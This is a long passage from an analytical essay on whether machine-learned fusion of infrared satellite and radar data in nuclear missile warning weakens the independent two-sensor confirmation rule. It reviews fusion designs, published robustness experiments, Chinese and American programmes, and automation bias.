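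Wei and colleagues prefer decision-level fusion for ballistic missiles because it needs little bandwidth and can handle signals that arrive at different times. Their sensors were all simulated radars, but the argument seems stronger for combining radars with satellites, because radar and satellite data arrive minutes apart. The fused result depends heavily on how accurate each detector is, a drawback that *RadarXFormer* (2026) notes for radar and cameras.

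Using separate detectors does not guarantee that one sensor can veto the other's detection. De Zan and colleagues' late-fusion system keeps a drone that only one camera's detector has found, and when both find it, the system uses the higher of the two confidence scores. This amounts to an OR rule, which is reasonable when missing a drone is a greater concern than a false alarm.

Late fusion also has to match the detections. De Zan and colleagues merge two detections if their centres are within 50 pixels. For the simulated launch, the tolerance would have to allow for a prediction error of tens of kilometres. The system fails to confirm a real missile if the tolerance is too tight, and can accept an unrelated object as confirmation if it is too loose.

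Designers can also replace the fixed rule with a trained model. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) describes a system that counts herons using one detector for visible images and another for thermal images. A decision tree, a trained model that applies a series of tests to its inputs, makes the final decision. Its inputs are three scores from the visible detector, one from the thermal detector, and a measure of how much the two detections overlap. The tree can also classify a reported detection as a false positive.

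A decision tree trained on simulated launches might learn to confirm an attack whenever the infrared score exceeds 0.9 and to use the radar score only below that. A diagram of the system would still show two detectors, but a low radar score could no longer block confirmation when the infrared score was above 0.9. The final verdict would be a single learned judgement, as in early and intermediate fusion. But the two original scores would still exist, so the crew could apply the AND rule themselves if the system displayed them.

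### Extra outputs for each sensor

An intermediate model can also produce a score for each sensor alongside the fused one, which looks like a way to get accuracy and separate verdicts from the same model. *Revisiting Radar Camera Alignment by Contrastive Learning for 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a model of this kind for cars, with a radar output that researchers trained together with the main task. The total error that training reduces is called the loss. With an extra output for each sensor, it might be

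L = L_fused + a·L_radar + b·L_infrared,

where a and b set how much the extra outputs count. The radar encoder contributes to both the radar error and the fused error. Training therefore also changes it in whatever way improves the fused verdict, and that depends on the infrared data that accompanied each radar example.

A radar detector is separate only if its score depends on radar data alone when the system is running and no infrared data influenced its parameters during training. In a jointly trained network, a radar output attached before the streams join meets the first condition but not the second. If it is attached after a cross-attention step that has added infrared information to the radar features, it meets neither. The radar score may still help diagnose a fault, but the crew should not count it as independent confirmation.

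Designers can avoid the problem by training the detectors separately, then freezing their parameters while training the fused part. Sakellariou and colleagues reused a radar classifier from earlier work and trained only their fusion layers, about 7.2 million parameters, on features that the sensors' own networks had already produced. A warning system built this way could show its crew the original detectors' outputs next to the fused score.

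The table compares the designs.

| Design | What a person can check for each sensor | Can one sensor trigger or veto alone? | Parameters influenced by both sensors' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw readings | Depends on training | All |
| Intermediate fusion, trained jointly | Raw readings; the features are not verdicts | Depends on training | All, including the encoders |
| Intermediate fusion with an extra output per sensor, trained jointly | Raw readings and a score for each sensor, but not from separate detectors | Depends on training | The encoders and the fused layers |
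| Intermediate fusion on frozen detectors | Each detector's own verdict, if the system keeps it | Depends on training | The fused layers only |
| Late fusion, fixed rule | Each detector's own verdict | AND: either can veto. OR: either can trigger | None |
| Late fusion, trained combiner | Each detector's own verdict, if the system keeps it | Depends on training | The combiner only |

### How accurate each type is

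Recent comparisons mostly favour combining the data before deciding whether a target is present. De Zan and colleagues tested an early-fusion and a late-fusion system on 400 aligned pairs of colour and thermal images. Early fusion scored 75.7 percent and late fusion 72 percent on mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and locates objects across all confidence thresholds. Early fusion also found 83 percent of the drones, against 77 percent for late fusion. However, the paper describes a paired dataset of the same size, with 300 images for training, so the models may have trained on some of the test images. The late-fusion system also used an OR rule, so the test does not show how a two-sensor rule would have performed.

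Intermediate fusion did slightly better than late fusion in *SpectraSentinel* (2025), which detects drones in colour and infrared images and attributes the gap to the lack of joint training in the late system. Intermediate fusion also did better in *CoVeRaP* (2025), but both of its inputs were radars. In the heron study, however, late fusion did better than early fusion for the main class.

Comparisons that include both radar and infrared are rarer. *A Composite Recognition Method Based on Multimode Mutual Attention Fusion Network* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined laser, infrared and millimetre-wave sensing, using data from rocket and drone experiments. Its attention-based network beat a pixel-level network and one that weighted features, with an accuracy of 0.98, or 0.96 under interference. The paper did not compare the network with separate detectors. *mmTherm* (2026) locates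 people with a thermal camera and a radar. On one measure, position error was 123.0 mm for radar alone, 84.2 mm for learned feature fusion, and 71.3 mm for a version that also used the known geometry of the thermal camera. This suggests that engineers should calculate the alignment where they can rather than leave a model to learn it, though sensor data on people in a room are much easier to align than data on a plume and a warhead.

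Among the drone studies, Sakellariou and colleagues used the sensors most similar to those in missile warning, but their results need the most careful reading. Their F1 score, which balances missed drones against false alarms, rose from 0.91 with the thermal camera to 0.93 with both cameras and 0.95 with the radar added. But the three models were tested on different sets, of 3,209, 2,662 and 1,956 samples, because the researchers dropped detections that had no match in the other sensors. They also matched each camera detection with the nearest radar detection that had the same label, drone or false alarm, which a live system would not have. This pairing left out every case in which one sensor had detected a drone and the other something harmless, the kind of disagreement the two-sensor rule is meant to catch. Even without those cases, the three-sensor model classified 92 of 1,521 harmless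 samples, or about 6 percent, as drones.

In principle, joint models should have some advantage because they can use information that the two detectors' scores alone leave out. A real missile's plume and radar echo lie on one trajectory, so agreement between the infrared and radar tracks is evidence that the missile is real. A written rule can also use this evidence if each detector passes on its track along with its score. The rule can then check whether the tracks fit the same path, much as NORAD staff do now.

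None of these tasks closely resembles missile warning. The sensors usually observe the target together and from nearby, and researchers can record as many real drones as they like. The test sets are also far too small to measure the error rates that matter for missile warning. A system that raised no false alarms on 400 harmless events could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 130, at 95 percent confidence. Mean average precision and F1 measure only the final output, so a design can gain several points on either while its two sensors raise false alarms at the same time more often.

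## What is publicly known about learned fusion in missile warning

Researchers publish their work on fusion, but governments keep most details of their warning systems secret. This makes it hard to find out whether any country has put a joint model between its sensors and its leaders. The worry about such a model rests on four premises:

1. The two-sensor rule works because the two sensors' errors are largely independent.
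2. A joint model makes those errors shared.
3. A nuclear-armed state will use a joint model when it confirms an attack.
4. Operators will rely on the model's fused verdict instead of checking each sensor.

Arithmetic supports the first premise, since even a small correlation between rare errors multiplies the number of false confirmations. Outsiders can't tell how close to independent the errors of real satellites and radars are, because governments presumably classify the false-alarm records. The second premise is about how models learn, so experiments on trained models can test it better than military documents can. Those documents are mainly relevant to the third and fourth premises, and much of what analysts have written about both is inference.

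### China

The strongest published claim that fusion is weakening the two-sensor rule concerns China. In an April 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Richter and Makena Tom argued that China's warning posture "likely lacks" the rule's safeguards. China has the equipment to apply the rule, since its large radars and infrared satellites can detect incoming ICBMs. Richter and Tom are more concerned with how command centres handle the data. Officers can apply the rule only if they know which sensor produced each detection, and a fused verdict can make that harder to trace.

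The direct evidence for Chinese work on fusion consists of three technical papers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xue Guibin and colleagues, from two PLA units, designed a system to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data from several sensors. Richter and Tom link the units to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang. The other two papers, from 2017 and 2018, describe a neural network that combines a missile's measured characteristics from several sensors into one output. Li Changxi and Lin Han worked on both, so the three papers come from only two teams, and none is later than 2022.

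Richter and Tom do not specify which sensors the three systems combine. If the sensors were all radars, as in the simulation by Wei and colleagues, fusing their data would leave infrared as a separate check, and the two-sensor rule would still hold. Even a design that fused radar with infrared would only show what some engineers were working on, since officers could still have orders to check each sensor separately.

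Other PLA-linked papers that Richter and Tom cite deal with only one type of sensor. A 2019 study examined what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites, and a 2020 review covered ways to suppress them. Improving infrared detection would make the two-sensor rule work better. Richter and Tom, however, think this research shows that the PLA prefers technical fixes for false alarms to political or regulatory safeguards that might slow its response.

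Richter and Tom have some evidence that speed is a priority for China's military. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response as essential and barely mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed detections, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. Richter and Tom also report praise for a Rocket Force research official who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. Waiting for radar confirmation would take up much of an ICBM's flight time, so an organisation with these priorities might well resist it.

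Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusing data does not prove that China lacks the two-sensor rule. They name three signs that would suggest it has one:

- evidence that fused outputs only advise or support, and are not the basis for using nuclear weapons;
- separate assessments for each type of sensor, which they also call "dual algorithms";
- more discussion of false alarms in strategic warning by political leaders.

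Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions, but this is weak evidence that the rule is absent. Even Strategic Command's warning instruction became public only because the Nautilus Institute requested it, and Richter and Tom cite no Chinese equivalent. Their article does include something close to the third sign. A writer in the *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and in 2024 the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo warned that raising nuclear readiness would make false alarms more likely. Neither was a political leader, but the subject is clearly not taboo.

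The article's conclusion is milder than its summary. Richter and Tom conclude that China is not "currently pursuing robust dual phenomenology requirements as a strategic priority". Their evidence fits this milder claim better, because it shows interest in fusion and a preference for speed, but not what Chinese warning crews must do before they report an attack.

There are reasons to expect China to adopt fusion sooner than the United States. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has no Cold War equipment to retrofit, so it can introduce new technology faster. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states take fewer dangerous risks with nuclear AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. China has long had a small nuclear force and has tried to make it more likely to survive an attack, partly by reacting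 faster. By Horowitz's reasoning, China would gain more from faster automated warning than a country with a large submarine fleet would. His argument is theoretical, since he sees "only nascent evidence, at best" of how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems.

### American plans and programmes

In his annual posture statement to the Senate in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wrote that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. According to Saltini and colleagues, this was the first posture statement with a section on AI and nuclear command. It presented AI as central to modernisation, including data processing, information-sharing with allies and decision support. In the main passage on AI, Cotton promised a human "in the loop" but did not mention fusing infrared and radar data.

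Saltini and colleagues infer that AI fusion will speed up confirmation, introducing the claim with "we can assume". They base it on Strategic Command's priorities, hints in official documents and the work of research centres. In places they are more confident than their evidence justifies. They support the general claim that AI could fuse sensor data faster by citing a paper on detecting faults in electricity-grid equipment. They also think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let American nuclear weapons laboratories or their overseers test language models. Those agreements concern research and the risks of the models, so they provide little evidence about software that interprets satellite and radar data.

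In *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the space-policy specialist Peter Hays (not the Hayes who analysed the Strategic Command instruction) reports that the military is exploring AI to improve sensor integration and to separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections. He cites a 2024 article from Space Systems Command, which develops equipment for the Space Force. He also reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter. But he finds that the United States "has not made an explicit policy decision" to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

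In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026), the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Agahi reports no later developments, including whether the Space Force adopted the software.

The software's effect on the two-sensor rule would depend on which sensors' tracks it filters. If it filtered only radar tracks, the satellites would still provide a separate check. But if the same filter processed both satellite and radar tracks, it could wrongly discard a real missile from both, or let the same harmless object through in both. It is unclear from Agahi's description which type of sensor supplies the tracks.

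The clearest public request for a fused verdict came in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the office asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, find relationships that human analysts would miss, and issue alerts with confidence scores. The request allows for analysts approving each step, human supervision only, or full automation. The software should also pass results directly to automated command systems.

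The office wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. Companies must show that their software detects, characterises and attributes events faster and more accurately than existing systems. Peck lists no requirement for a separate assessment from each type of sensor. The request covers "space and missile threats", and neither Peck nor the passages he quotes connect it to the nuclear warning system. Agahi discusses it alongside the modernisation of nuclear command, but this is not evidence that nuclear warning crews will use the tool.

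Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a more cautious assessment to War on the Rocks in June 2026. They described nuclear uses of AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work was continuing, such as cybersecurity for command systems. Their description is compatible with the Defense Innovation Unit's request three months later if that request is for missile defence and intelligence.

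The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, is more alarming. It describes AI being added to systems that predict when a nuclear weapon is about to be launched, so that the United States can try to prevent the launch. Such prediction happens before there is a plume or radar echo to detect, while the two-sensor rule applies after a launch. The article could therefore be right about prediction and Depp and Scharre right about warning.

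The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The American evidence only partly supports the third premise. The military wants learned fusion for missile threats and has explored it for sensor integration, but none of these sources documents a joint model that confirms nuclear attacks.

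### Systems next to nuclear warning

Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a joint model could affect a nuclear decision without being part of the warning system. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems, but he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Leaders might not know that AI had shaped their picture of events. The Defense Innovation Unit's request, made after Shanahan wrote this in September 2025, describes the kind of tool he had in mind.

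Such a tool could undermine the two-sensor rule indirectly. The NORAD commander weighs sensor reports against current intelligence. Suppose a fusion tool raises an alert partly because of a faint radar track, and the alert reaches NORAD as intelligence. If the crew sees the same track on the radar display, the commander may think two separate sources point to an attack when both rely on one radar. This could happen even if everyone followed the warning system's rules.

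Missile defence puts more pressure on designers to automate, because interceptors have to launch quickly. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will combine sensors and interceptors in space with automated command. Its manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the system could keep humans fully in the loop in peacetime and add automation as a threat accelerated (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, expressed a similar view, saying he wanted to move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

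These officers were talking about shooting missiles down, where a mistaken launch might waste an interceptor but would not start a nuclear war. A fast fused assessment makes more sense there. But the command Piper helps run also assesses nuclear attacks, and strategic and theater warning already share satellites and ground stations. If defence crews and warning crews worked from the same fused picture, a model designed for interception could influence the judgement that the two-sensor rule is meant to protect. Guetlein's plan to add automation as a threat accelerates would also give automation a larger role during a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

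### What governments have promised

Governments have made several public commitments about AI and nuclear weapons, most of them about human control. Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, wording that also appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. "Informing" could include missile warning. Yet the military could keep this promise and still abandon the two-sensor rule, for example if an officer received a single fused score of 0.97, judged it credible and passed it on.

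In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The text Hays quotes mentions three: how weapons systems function, how forces validate orders, and the need for positive human action to carry out a presidential decision. It does not mention the evidence that reaches the president before that decision.

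Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged in 2022 to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz counts this pledge among statements by four countries, including China, that they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. That is a generous reading, because the 2022 text never mentions AI, as Shanahan notes. Shanahan also found that a draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version left out nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments shows how Britain, France or China combines sensor data.

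Russia is not among the four countries on Horowitz's list. He discusses its warning and command systems in the Soviet period, including the satellites that gave false warnings of missiles in 1983 and Perimeter, a system built to preserve the ability to retaliate. By most accounts, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Neither system used machine learning, so they offer little guidance on how Russia might use fusion now.

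None of the official commitments that Hays, Horowitz and Shanahan quote mentions a second sensor. The clearest support for keeping a second sensor is Hays's argument that fusion algorithms must preserve "corroborated indications from independent sensors". He also warns that automation could bypass the sensors needed to check a first report. He writes as an independent analyst, so his argument is a recommendation, not a government requirement.

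### Whether operators would trust the fused verdict

The fourth premise depends on how operators behave. Richter and Tom suggest that operators facing an attack within minutes may choose a high-confidence fused verdict over two separate assessments, but they give no evidence from Chinese crews. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much and fail to look for its errors *automation bias*. Horowitz cites experiments on it going back to the 1990s, including work on pilots in automated cockpits, and worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might leave the judgement to the machine.

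Hays thinks human oversight often fails under time pressure, complexity and overload. He warns about acceleration by citing the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew had too little time to deliberate before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from other settings, but the pressures in missile warning are similar or worse, and operators have little time to question a score that looks decisive.

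Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the premise. Militaries want their systems to work, and difficulty in validating AI has slowed its adoption by the American armed forces. Militaries also have strong incentives to train warning crews to resist automation bias. He expects users to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, once its failures are familiar. A warning model would probably handle years of test launches and space launches correctly, so its crew might instead trust it more each year without ever seeing how it behaves in an attack.

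Past crews did not always believe their computers. Petrov doubted a high-confidence warning because the reported attack was so small, and the officers of June 1980 had sensor data that contradicted their displays. The fourth premise is therefore plausible, but whether it holds depends largely on what else an operator can see.

Strategic Air Command introduced a cross-check after the 1980 alarms. A similar order could limit automation bias in a fused system, as long as the crew still received a separate assessment from each sensor.

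## How joint training makes errors shared

Two detectors share an error when both depend on the same thing and that thing is wrong. In a joint model, the shared thing might be a parameter, a threshold, a label, a simulated attack or a line of code. Training a separate detector for each sensor removes some of these dependencies but not others.

### Shared parameters and one threshold

The fused layers of a joint model use one set of parameters for both sensors' data. Suppose engineers retrain the model because it keeps mistaking one kind of sunlit cloud for a missile plume. Retraining lowers the score for those clouds by adjusting parameters, some of which also affect how the model scores radar tracks. Correcting the infrared error can therefore create a radar error that the engineers had no reason to look for.

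Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, used a linear model to show why accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal how far one faulty sensor can move the output. With invented numbers, suppose the correct output is

y = z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃,

where only the infrared data contain z₁, only the radar data contain z₂, and both contain z₃, which might describe the missile's path. The model can take z₃ from the infrared data with weight g₁ and from the radar data with weight g₂. Any two weights that add up to 10 give a perfect answer on clean data. If a fault then adds 1 to each quantity in the infrared data, the output is wrong by 1 + g₁, which is 10 if g₁ is 9 and 2 if g₁ is 1. With equal weights the output is wrong by 6 whichever sensor has the fault, so even a balanced model passes on errors from either one.

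Each further layer of fusion can spread a fault in one input more widely. *MERP* (2026) describes a model that recognises emotions from three types of input. When one input was missing, the similarity between the model's features and their normal values, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.921 after the first of six fusion layers to 0.794 after the sixth.

Separate training removes this route because infrared data then do not affect the radar detector's parameters. Extracting the radar branch from a joint model is a worse option. *Representation Space Constrained Learning with Modality Decoupling for Multimodal Object Detection* (2025), a study of visible and infrared images, reports that even the better single-sensor branches of joint models perform worse than models trained on one sensor's data.

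A joint model with one output also has only one threshold. In a crisis, a commander may want the satellites to report fainter plumes. Operators of separate detectors can lower the infrared threshold and leave the radar threshold alone. If the two detectors' errors are independent, a tenfold rise in infrared false alarms then causes only a tenfold rise in false confirmations. Operators of a joint model can lower only the fused score's threshold, which also relaxes the standard for the radar evidence that is supposed to check the satellites. Separate training avoids this problem as long as each detector keeps its own threshold.

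### Shared labels

Someone has to label the training examples by deciding whether an ambiguous event in the archive was a missile test, a space launch or falling debris. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a model learns everything from its training data, including any biased judgements in the labels.

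An analyst may label a doubtful radar track by looking up what the infrared satellites reported at the time. If they reported a harmless event as a missile, the label will contain the same error, and the radar detector will learn to make it. Training the two detectors separately does not prevent this if both teams use the same labelled archive. Avoiding this would require radar analysts to label their tracks without seeing the infrared reports, which would leave more doubtful cases unresolved and give the radar team fewer training examples.

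### Simulated attacks

Detectors have to learn what a mass nuclear attack looks like from simulation, because none is on record and recordings of single test launches don't show what a sensor would pick up if hundreds of missiles rose at once. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warns that scarce launch data may make a trained detector less accurate. He adds that even if synthetic data makes up for the shortage, a detector that is accurate in testing could still make a mistake in a real case.

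A simulator that supplies training examples for both sensors would calculate a missile's flight, then derive the plume for the satellites and the echo for the radars. If its designers have assumed the wrong burn time or number of decoys, the infrared and radar examples are both wrong. Two detectors trained separately on this simulator would still end up with the same mistake. Building two simulators may help less than it seems, because both teams would probably start from the same intelligence estimates of foreign missiles. Real recordings are better for keeping the detectors independent. Each team could train on its own sensor's records of test launches, space launches and harmless events, and use simulation only for events nobody has recorded.

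If every attack in the training set is simulated and every harmless event is real, a model can do well in training just by telling simulated data from real data, perhaps because the simulated signals contain too little noise. It could then miss a real attack, and it would probably report an attack if given simulated data.

Simulated data reached NORAD's live computers in November 1979. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI that integrated all the warning sensors would "almost certainly" have taken the incident for a real attack, because realistic training material contains all the sensor data that an attack would produce. The article attributes the incident to a training tape, which the National Security Archive disputes, but the argument applies equally to simulation software. Two separately trained detectors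 would probably have made the same mistake on the computers that received the simulated data, but a detector at each sensor site would have received only its own sensor's readings.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended multi-sensor fusion in nuclear warning "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections", as Tamburrini reports. Fusion can do this for errors that begin in one sensor, but not for errors that come from an assumption about attacks that the model has learned for both sensors.

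### Features trained to agree

Engineers sometimes add a training objective that rewards a model for giving similar features to infrared and radar data from the same event, which makes the two streams easier to combine. The car system described earlier does this for radar and camera data using contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of matching inputs and usually pushes apart those of different ones.

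Suppose the features are single scores. The radar data from a harmless event would by themselves lead to a score of 0.2, but the infrared encoder has mistakenly given the event 0.9. If training chooses the radar score f to minimise

(f − 0.2)² + c(f − 0.9)²,

where c sets the importance of agreement, the best value is f = (0.2 + 0.9c) / (1 + c). With c = 1, f is 0.55. The radar score has passed a threshold of 0.5 because of the infrared error, although the echo hasn't changed. In practice the label "no launch" would push both scores down on any event in the training set. The danger is greater for events outside it, where no label corrects the infrared encoder and the radar encoder may still respond in the same way.

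*Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) limits how closely the features of different inputs have to agree. When one input became noisy, its model generally lost accuracy more smoothly than the baseline, with notable improvement for millimetre-wave radar and WiFi. *MER-DG* (2026) makes jointly trained video and audio encoders less dependent on each other, and its fused model lost less accuracy when researchers added noise to one encoder's features.

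Training the detectors separately removes the pressure on them to agree, unless engineers train the radar detector to copy another detector's outputs. This technique, called distillation, is already in use for cars. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a camera and radar detector distilled from one that uses laser ranging. A warning radar detector trained to copy the infrared detector would agree with it more often, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

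### Shared preparation and software releases

Before any detector runs, software has to correct the raw data, attach times and match the records. If a shared program stamps the radar readings ten seconds late, a missile moving at 7 km a second appears 70 km from where it should be. The system might then fail to match the radar track with the missile's plume, or match the plume with something else. Similarly, if a shared list of expected launches is missing an entry, both detectors treat an announced research rocket as unexpected.

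The matching step can also prevent one sensor's data from contradicting the other's. Zhou and colleagues explain that in many car systems, the model first finds candidate objects in the camera data and then keeps only the radar readings that match a candidate. A warning system that used infrared in the same way would discard radar evidence of a missile that the satellites had missed. Training the detectors separately does not fix errors in data preparation, because both detectors can still receive data from the same faulty program. Each detector needs its own program to prepare the raw readings, and any matching should happen after both detectors have produced their results.

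Software releases carry a similar risk. Engineers normally freeze a model's parameters before they deploy it, and Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used system that keeps learning afterwards, so a flaw stays until the next release. Each release of a joint model changes how the system interprets both sensors, so a new flaw affects both at once. Separately trained detectors can also share a software library or a deployment team, but operators can update them at different times, so that one always runs a version whose behaviour the crew already knows. In June 1980 a single faulty chip put wrong numbers into warnings about both submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs, and a faulty release could do the same without any hardware fault.

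### A launch that is not in the training data

Suppose a company launches a new kind of small rocket from a platform in the North Pacific. Its engines burn for four minutes, then it coasts upwards for several minutes before a last stage puts the payload into orbit. In the training data, space rockets burn almost without a break for eight minutes or more, and every rocket whose engines stop after four minutes is a missile. These details and the scores below are invented.

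The infrared record looks like that of an ICBM. When a radar detects the rocket at minute 12, the last stage has not fired, so the payload and its spent stage are on an arc that would bring them down near the American coast. Both sensors have correctly measured a real rocket, but the software still has to interpret the measurements.

A joint model gives the launch a fused score of 0.97. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that a trained model still produces a prediction for inputs far from any training example, without any sign that the input is unfamiliar. Ensembles of models and calibrated scores can help flag such cases but do not eliminate them. The crew receives one confident score and has no second one to compare it with.

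Two detectors trained on the same simulator also fail. The infrared detector gives 0.95 and the radar detector 0.90 because both learned from the simulator that a short burn followed by coasting means a missile. An AND rule then wrongly confirms an attack. This may be worse than the joint model's error because the crew sees two agreeing verdicts and has more reason to believe them. Separate parameters and thresholds do not help because the gap is in the detectors' shared training data.

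Suppose a different team built the radar detector and trained it on years of recorded tracks. The recordings include older rockets that coasted before their last burn, and the detector gives this one a score of 0.15. The AND rule withholds confirmation, and the crew can check the launch schedule or wait for the last stage to fire. The radar check works here because its team's data included such rockets and the other team's did not. If no earlier rocket had coasted this way, neither team would have had an example to train on, and both detectors could still have been wrong.

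A shared simulator does less harm when the launch is unusual to only one sensor. Suppose a rocket used a new fuel with a strange plume but flew an ordinary path to orbit. The infrared detector might classify it as a missile while the radar detector, trained on the same simulator, correctly classified it as a space launch from its path. A joint model might also get this right, depending on how training had weighted the two streams.

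### When only one input is wrong

The two-sensor rule is meant to contain errors that begin in one sensor. To test whether joint models also contain such errors, several experiments have corrupted one input and left the others intact.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest results. They tested models with three inputs on recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting road users, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They altered one input at a time, choosing the most damaging change within small limits. For car detection, the inputs were a camera image, a depth map from laser ranging and a depth map from stereo cameras. The table gives average precision in percent.

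| System | All inputs intact | Camera corrupted | Laser depth corrupted | Stereo depth corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Separately trained models, outputs averaged | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Joint model trained to spot the odd input | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

Corrupting one of the three inputs made the ordinary joint model fail, even though the other two were intact. A model trained without the corrupted input scored between 90.4 and 93.2, so the intact inputs contained enough information to find the cars. In the kitchen task, accuracy at naming the action's verb fell from 59 percent to 0.2 percent or less.

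Separate training did not help either, because the researchers averaged the outputs, and a very high or very low score from one model can outweigh moderate scores from the other two. Under an AND rule, someone who corrupted one sensor's data could block confirmation of a real attack but could not produce a false confirmation alone. The experiment is therefore evidence against averaging as much as against joint training. It also shows a worst case, since a dirty lens or an electronic fault would rarely produce the most damaging alteration possible.

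Zhou and colleagues tested both ordinary faults and deliberate interference. They took five published systems that combine a car's camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance, and degraded one sensor at a time. Strong blurring of the front camera's images cut the main accuracy score of both object detectors by about a quarter, although the radar data were intact. The average error of one distance estimator rose fivefold.

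Radar faults did far less damage. When the researchers removed 70 percent of the radar points, the same accuracy score fell by less than 3 percent for both object detectors. It fell by no more than 7 percent when they added false points equal to half the original number. The models could tolerate false radar data partly because radar had little influence on their output, which also made it less useful for cross-checking. For the same reason, good radar data could not make up for blurred camera images.

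Contradictory inputs more closely resemble two sensors that disagree. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, built 4,080 test cases from questions about subjects such as a barking dog. They started with video, sound and text about the same subject, then replaced one or more of them with material about something else. People could identify the subject from any single input about 94 percent of the time, so the three were equally informative.

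Ten general-purpose AI models lost 9 percentage points of accuracy on average when one input was wrong. Wrong text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and wrong video by 6.1, while wrong sound had little effect. When all three inputs were wrong, human judges thought that declining to answer was right in about 98 percent of cases. Two of the models declined in fewer than 20 percent of cases when asked for a direct answer, and the models' confidence stayed between roughly 60 and 100 percent. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised one model's accuracy on intact inputs from 90 to 96 percent, but when all three inputs were wrong, that model correctly declined only 51 percent of the time, down from 81 percent.

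One dominant input may explain much of the damage. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) examined Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, under 29 combinations of corrupted inputs. None lowered its performance more than removing words from the text alone did. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) offers a way to count cases in which a single input produces a wrong answer with high confidence and that answer changes the final decision. Testers of a warning model could count how often infrared or radar data alone did this.

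Most of these systems are very different from missile warning systems, and a sensor fault is unlikely to resemble a missing word. But the car experiments used real sensor data, including radar, and like the others, they showed that good data from a second input does not automatically stop an error in the first.

### Training a model to notice disagreement

Joint training can also make a model better at recognising that its inputs conflict, which a detector with only one sensor cannot do. Yang and colleagues gave their joint model a small additional network that compared the three inputs' features and predicted which one, if any, did not fit. The model then gave more weight to a combination that left that input out. They trained the new parts on corrupted examples and kept the encoders fixed. As the table shows, this restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on intact data by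 about 3 points.

The extra network worked better when the inputs had more in common. In the car task it gave the right answer in 93.5 to 98.2 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In the kitchen task, where video, motion and sound overlapped less, the range was 66.8 to 88.6 percent. Infrared and radar data on a missile also have little in common apart from its path, and comparing the path in both requires the difficult matching across several minutes.

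The method needs at least three inputs to identify the faulty one. With two, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. That is enough for the two-sensor rule, because any disagreement is a reason to withhold confirmation. The main drawback would be false signs of disagreement. In the kitchen task, the network wrongly flagged about a third of intact cases, and a similar error rate in missile warning would often delay confirmation of a real attack.

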